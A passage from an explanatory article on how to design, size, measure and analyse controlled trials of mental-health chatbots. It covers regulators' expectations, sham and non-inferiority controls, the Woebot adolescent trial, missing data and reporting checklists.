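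The FDA has been stricter in other cases. Gallegos and colleagues built the KIOS sham at the FDA's request and showed the agency the proposed design before starting work. They argue that reSET-O's benefit might have come from having any app, which a usual-care trial can't rule out. A sham-controlled trial also supported Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression that Click Therapeutics developed with the drug company Otsuka. The FDA cleared Rejoyn in 2024 for adults who are also taking antidepressants.

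A company may prefer to run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether its chatbot is as good as an existing treatment. The FDA expects the active control in such a trial to have a known effect. Lutz and colleagues explain that the margin has to come from strong earlier trials of the existing treatment against placebo. The group therapy in the Kai trial would have been a poor choice of control because it did no better on anxiety than the waiting list.

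In November 2025 the FDA held an advisory meeting on mental health devices that use generative AI, though it doesn't have to follow the advice. At the end of that year it announced a pilot programme called TEMPO, which will let some medical professionals prescribe digital treatments before the FDA has formally approved them, according to *EPtalk by Dr. Jayne 2/5/26* (Dr. Jayne, 2026). The programme could produce useful information about who uses the treatments and what goes wrong. But if everyone in it gets the treatment, the results will have the same weakness as the Ash pilot.

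Germany has permanently added many health apps to its official list without sham-controlled trials. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications* reports that in most of the trials behind these apps, participants effectively knew which group they were in. The review argues for more use of sham apps, especially when patients rate their own symptoms, but notes that a comparison with standard care may better reflect how an app performs in practice.

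Because requirements vary this much, a developer should show the regulator the planned control before building it, as the KIOS team did. If the regulator wants a different comparison, changing a chatbot's instructions is much cheaper than repeating a trial.

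## Sizing, measuring and analysing the trial

A stricter control leaves a smaller difference between the groups, and a trial needs far more people to detect a small difference than a large one. With two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is d. Because d is squared, halving d quadruples the number of people needed.

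The table applies this to the invented tool with three different effect sizes.

| Control | d | People per group at the end | Needed at the start if 22% drop out | Needed at the start if half drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 0.8 | 25 | 32 | 50 |
| Usual care | 0.5 | 63 | 81 | 126 |
| Matched chatbot | 0.2 | 393 | 504 | 786 |

The 22% figure comes from *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and is the average drop-out among people given the tool in 41 trials. Some trials lose many more. *Digitally managing depression* reports a trial of the app juli in which half the participants dropped out by week 8, most of that half before week 2.

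Adjusting for people's starting scores multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and last scores. With the correlation of 0.59 that Tong and colleagues assumed, the number falls from 393 to about 256.

The groups in a trial of the tool, a matched chatbot and usual care don't have to be equally large either. In the invented example, the matched chatbot beats usual care by 0.3. With 393 people using that chatbot, about 113 in usual care are enough to detect this difference. The trial then needs about 900 people at the end instead of nearly 1,200.

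Researchers might decide that a 1-point benefit from the exercises isn't worth looking for, since 2 points is about the least that patients notice. A trial designed to detect 2 points (d = 0.4) needs 99 people per group. But if the exercises add 1 point, that trial has only a 29% chance of detecting that benefit.

Most psychiatric trials are too small to detect even moderate effects. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* (de Vries, Schoevers and colleagues, 2023) examined about 4,700 studies from Cochrane reviews. Only 12.4% of results on symptom scales and similar measures had 80% power to detect an effect size of 0.4. Median power to detect the average effect in a study's own meta-analysis was 49% to 63% against usual care or a waiting list, depending on the type of treatment, but only 7% to 13% in comparisons of two active treatments. By comparison, 5% of tests would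 be significant even if the two treatments were identical.

Effects were also about 20% smaller in adequately powered results than in underpowered ones, a difference that de Vries and colleagues consider consistent with selective reporting. A chatbot trial planned around the effects in small published trials will probably recruit too few people.

### Why "no difference" isn't equivalence

A small trial with an active control can't show that two products are equally good. With 30 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 PHQ-9 points on either side of the result. The ChatMind trial by Kuta and colleagues had only about a 17% chance of detecting a 0.2 advantage over ChatGPT, even if everyone had stayed to the end.

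A larger sample doesn't guarantee that a trial will detect a difference between treatments. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that a trial may also miss a difference because it lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to tell a better treatment from a worse one. If hardly anyone opens either app, for example, the groups will have similar outcomes even if one app is better.

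### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

In a non-inferiority trial, the margin is how much worse the tool is allowed to be than the existing treatment. The tool passes if the 95% confidence interval rules out a shortfall that large.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives two purposes for a non-inferiority trial, one of which is to show that a new treatment is better than placebo without including a placebo group. Researchers pool earlier trials of the existing treatment against placebo and take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval as the existing treatment's dependable benefit. The non-inferiority margin can't be larger than this, and should usually be well below it. In the agency's example, the interval runs from 10 to 16 points and the margin is 4, so a treatment that passes keeps at least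 (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 60% of the dependable benefit.

The other purpose is to show that patients wouldn't lose anything important by switching. The margin then also needs a clinical justification, and the European Medicines Agency expects it to be smaller than the smallest difference that matters to patients. By that standard, a margin of 2 points on the PHQ-9 is too large.

A trial comparing a chatbot with a therapist might base its margin on 0.55, the lower end of Cuijpers and colleagues' interval for therapy's advantage over usual care. Requiring the chatbot to keep at least half of that advantage gives a margin of 0.275, or about 1.4 PHQ-9 points. If the chatbot and the therapist are equally good, replacing d with the margin in the sample-size formula gives 208 people per group.

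Other evidence would give other margins. *A German climbing study on depression*, the protocol for a trial of bouldering therapy against group CBT, cites earlier effect sizes for group CBT of 0.4, 0.68 and 1.3. It halves the two lower figures to get margins of 0.2 and 0.34, and also uses a published margin of 1.9 PHQ-9 points, which is 0.38 if the standard deviation is 5. Those three margins would require 393, 136 and 109 people per group. A team that chose its margin after seeing the data could easily find one that its product meets, so the margin should be included in the trial's registration.

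### Whether the comparator worked

Two treatments can also produce similar results because neither works. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) accepts non-inferiority as proof that a drug works only if the existing treatment reliably beats placebo in similar trials. It lists depression and anxiety among the conditions where effective drugs often fail to beat placebo. In such cases, the FDA regards only a finding of superiority as interpretable.

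When a trial is run carelessly, missed sessions, unsuitable participants and extra treatment outside the trial tend to make the two groups look alike. This counts against the new product in a superiority trial, but can help it pass a non-inferiority trial.

*A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Gleason, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of Woebot for teenagers with group CBT by video. The researchers, who include staff of Woebot's maker, randomised 141 patients aged 13 to 17 at a US children's hospital. They set a non-inferiority margin of 2 points on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on self-harm. After four weeks, Woebot's users scored 0.67 points lower than the CBT group, with an interval from 2.30 lower to 0.96 higher. Woebot met the test for non-inferiority because even the least favourable end of that interval,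 0.96 points higher, was below the 2-point margin.

But the CBT group's average fell only from 11.16 to 9.42. A product that left scores unchanged would have finished about 1.7 points behind CBT, which is within the margin. One would also expect a fall of this size without any special treatment. Control groups with moderate symptoms in Tong and colleagues' analysis improved by 0.32 standard deviations in the first eight weeks, which is 1.7 points here. Gleason and colleagues shortened the hospital's course from six sessions to four to match the app, and they acknowledge that this might have led to a false positive. The trial supports the claim that Woebot did no worse than this short course, but it provides hardly any evidence that either helped.

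A third group on usual care would have shown whether they did. The European Medicines Agency considers a three-group trial with a placebo suitable, and sometimes necessary, where the existing treatment's effect varies a lot. The bouldering trial has a third group that exercises, so its researchers can check whether CBT works better than exercise.

### What to measure, and when

Once participants know what they will get, but before it could have changed their mood, researchers should ask how much they expect to benefit. Ratings from before randomisation can't show whether the tool raised more hope than the control did, and ratings from week four partly reflect how people already feel. The end of the first session is a good time to ask because users have seen the product, but their scores on the PHQ-9, which covers two weeks, have hardly had time to change. The usual-care group can answer a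 similar question about how they expect to feel in eight weeks.

Trials that use a matched chatbot as the control should also ask participants which version they think they have. Answers given at the end of the trial are hard to interpret. Suppose participants guess only from their mood, so that everyone who feels better guesses the full tool and everyone else guesses the control. If 60% of the tool group and 40% of the control group feel better, 60% of each group will guess correctly. Blinding will seem to have failed, although the only clue was the tool's own benefit. Asking after a few days as well, with a "don't know" option and a question about the reason for the guess, makes it easier to distinguish failed blinding from a benefit.

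As well as using questionnaires, trials should have depression assessed by interviewers who don't know which group each participant is in, and should ask participants not to mention their chatbot. The FDA notes that knowing the groups may also affect how hard other staff pursue missing answers and which statistical analysis they choose. In the ChatMind trial, the analysts knew the groups, although other team members reviewed their code and decisions.

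The timing of the main outcome can also favour one treatment. The FDA gives the example of painkillers for toothache, where weighting early pain scores more heavily favours the faster drug. A companion that cheers people up for an hour will look best straight after a conversation. For low mood, a sensible schedule would measure depression at eight weeks and again some months later, after access has ended. Gleason and colleagues followed patients for another four weeks after treatment, but only to check safety.

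An important strength of the trial's safety checks was that staff phoned the parents of both groups every two weeks. They recorded two adverse events in each group, none serious. With only 71 Woebot users, the true rate of serious events could still be about 4%. The app's automatic crisis detection went off three times, all false alarms, including one set off by a patient writing about "dyed" hair. Two Woebot users said they missed the app once it was gone. A trial of a companion should ask everyone about this.

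All groups should report any medication or therapy they start and any use of other chatbots. Recording new psychological treatment is better than banning it, although Kuta and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't tell participants to avoid starting it.

### Analysing everyone, including those who leave

The main analysis should follow the intention-to-treat principle, which keeps all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the product. A per-protocol analysis includes only people who followed the trial protocol, which in the Woebot trial excluded 59 of the 141 patients. Some researchers, including Gleason and colleagues, want non-inferiority to hold in both analyses. The European Medicines Agency now advises against routine per-protocol analyses because the people who remain are no longer a random sample of each group.

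Researchers should keep sending questionnaires to people who have deleted the app, because someone who stops using the tool may still be willing to answer them. In *Effectiveness of a Mobile App Intervention for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, 58% of participants completed the six-week questionnaire, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the others were tired of the app or of the questions. Fewer people dropped out of the waiting-list group, perhaps because they still wanted the app.

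Unequal drop-out of this kind is common. Jabir and colleagues found that the odds of leaving were 1.22 times as high in the tool group as in the control group in trials of up to eight weeks (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.50), and 1.33 times as high in longer trials (1.08 to 1.65). At that second ratio, if 22% of the control group leaves, about 27% of the tool group does. The people who leave can also differ from those who stay. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, significantly more people left the chatbot group by the one-month follow-up. Across both groups, the average starting PHQ-9 score was 9.6 for those who left and 7.0 for those who stayed.

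Common methods for missing data estimate the missing answers from the ones people did give, assuming that someone who left would have fared like someone who stayed and had similar earlier scores. If people leave because the tool has just stopped helping, these estimates are too optimistic. Kuta and colleagues tested whether their data were missing completely at random and found no significant evidence against it (p = 0.06). But people who felt more positive about AI were more likely to complete the final survey, so the answers probably weren't missing completely at random.

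Researchers can't fully check the assumption about missing participants' outcomes, so they should work out how wrong it would have to be to change the result. Suppose a tool appears to be 1 point better than its control, and 22% of the tool group is missing. The benefit disappears if the missing people did 1 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 4.5 points worse on average than the analysis assumed, which is a large difference. If half the group is missing, the benefit disappears if they did only 2 points worse.

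Filling in missing scores in both groups from the same pool makes the groups look more alike. This is cautious when the tool appears better, but in a non-inferiority trial it can hide that the tool is worse. Researchers also need to account for the uncertainty in the estimated scores. Gleason and colleagues lacked complete final scores for 28% of patients, partly because a platform failed to send reminders. They estimated the missing scores five times and analysed the average, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. Woebot still met the non-inferiority criterion when they used only complete answers.

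### Engagement, alliance and mediation

If people used the tool much more than the control, adjusting for use or comparing only the heavy users can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose each group has 50 determined people, who improve by 6 points whichever chatbot they get, and 50 others, who improve by 2. Neither chatbot has any effect, but people enjoy the tool more.

| | Tool | Control chatbot |
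|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 determined, 25 others | 50 determined |
| Average improvement of heavy users | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Average improvement of everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Among heavy users, the tool seems to be 1.3 points worse, but only because it attracted people who were going to improve less. Comparing everyone in the two groups gives the right answer. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but it doesn't make the heavy users in each group alike, because the product influences who uses it heavily. Adjusting for alliance causes the same problem. It may also remove part of a real benefit, if the tool works by making people feel understood. Adjusting for things measured before randomisation, such as severity or attitude to AI, is safe.

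Mediation analysis estimates how much of a benefit passes through a factor such as alliance. Suppose the tool raises alliance by 0.5 points more than the control does, and each extra point of alliance goes with a PHQ-9 score 2 points lower. The estimated benefit through alliance is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 point on the PHQ-9.

Randomisation supports the 0.5 but not the 2, which is the effect of alliance only if alliance changes before mood does and no third factor explains both, as Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers require. That factor could be another effect of the tool, such as better sleep. Measuring alliance early and depression later helps establish the order but doesn't rule out a third factor. Randomising people to warmer and colder versions of a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did, gives much better evidence about warmth. The same caution applies to expectancy, which researchers should report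 for each group rather than try to subtract its effect from the result.

### Designs for a high placebo response

Drug researchers have developed designs for conditions in which many people improve on placebo. In a placebo lead-in, everyone first takes a placebo that they believe is the drug, and the researchers often exclude those who improve and randomise the rest. *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* describes the sequential parallel design, which Fava and colleagues proposed to reduce the placebo response and the number of people needed. Researchers randomise people to drug or placebo, usually with more on placebo, and then re-randomise those who didn't improve on placebo.

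The researchers combine the two stages with a weight, w, that they choose in advance:

combined effect = w × effect in stage one + (1 − w) × effect in stage two

If a tool beat its control chatbot by 1 point in stage one and by 2 points among the people who hadn't improved, a weight of 0.6 on stage one would give a combined effect of 1.4 points. That figure is neither the benefit for everyone who joined nor the benefit for those who hadn't improved. Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of such weighted averages in *Estimating Causal Treatment Effects in Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trials*.

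In the first stage of the researchers' own proposal, a doctor prescribes a placebo under an invented drug name, with as little extra contact as in ordinary care. In the second stage, they randomise everyone who agrees to continue. They then estimate how the drug's benefit depends on the placebo response, and recalculate that benefit for the level of placebo response seen in the first stage. They have tested the method only in simulations.

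These designs work poorly for conversational tools. The first stage must not affect the second, but participants remember a chatbot and may keep habits they picked up from it. They would also notice a change of chatbot, and those who learn that the first was a placebo may trust the next one less. Excluding people who improve with friendly conversation would also remove many of the people a companion tool is meant for.

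The second stage of a sequential trial could still answer the narrower question of whether a therapy chatbot works better than continuing with a general assistant for people the assistant hasn't helped. The FDA sees value in trials of people who didn't respond to the control treatment, provided that nobody extends the results to everyone else.

For most trials of companion tools, a run-in without any chatbot is more suitable. People complete the PHQ-9 twice, a week or two apart, and join only if their second score, which serves as the baseline, is still above the cut-off. This excludes some people whose low mood was already passing and who had little room to benefit, and it doesn't require deceiving anyone.

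### What to report about the control group

A trial report should state:

- what the control group received, what the researchers told its members about it, and whether they expected to get the tool later;
- for a control chatbot, the model and its instructions, what the researchers left out, and how often it appeared in the conversations anyway;
- how much each group used its product, and what other treatment and chatbots it used;
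- how much each group expected to benefit, and when the researchers asked;
- which version people thought they had, if the researchers concealed this;
- how many people in each group answered at each follow-up, and how the analysis dealt with the rest;
- how the researchers looked for harms in each group, and what they found;
- the difference or margin the trial was designed around, and the date of its registration.
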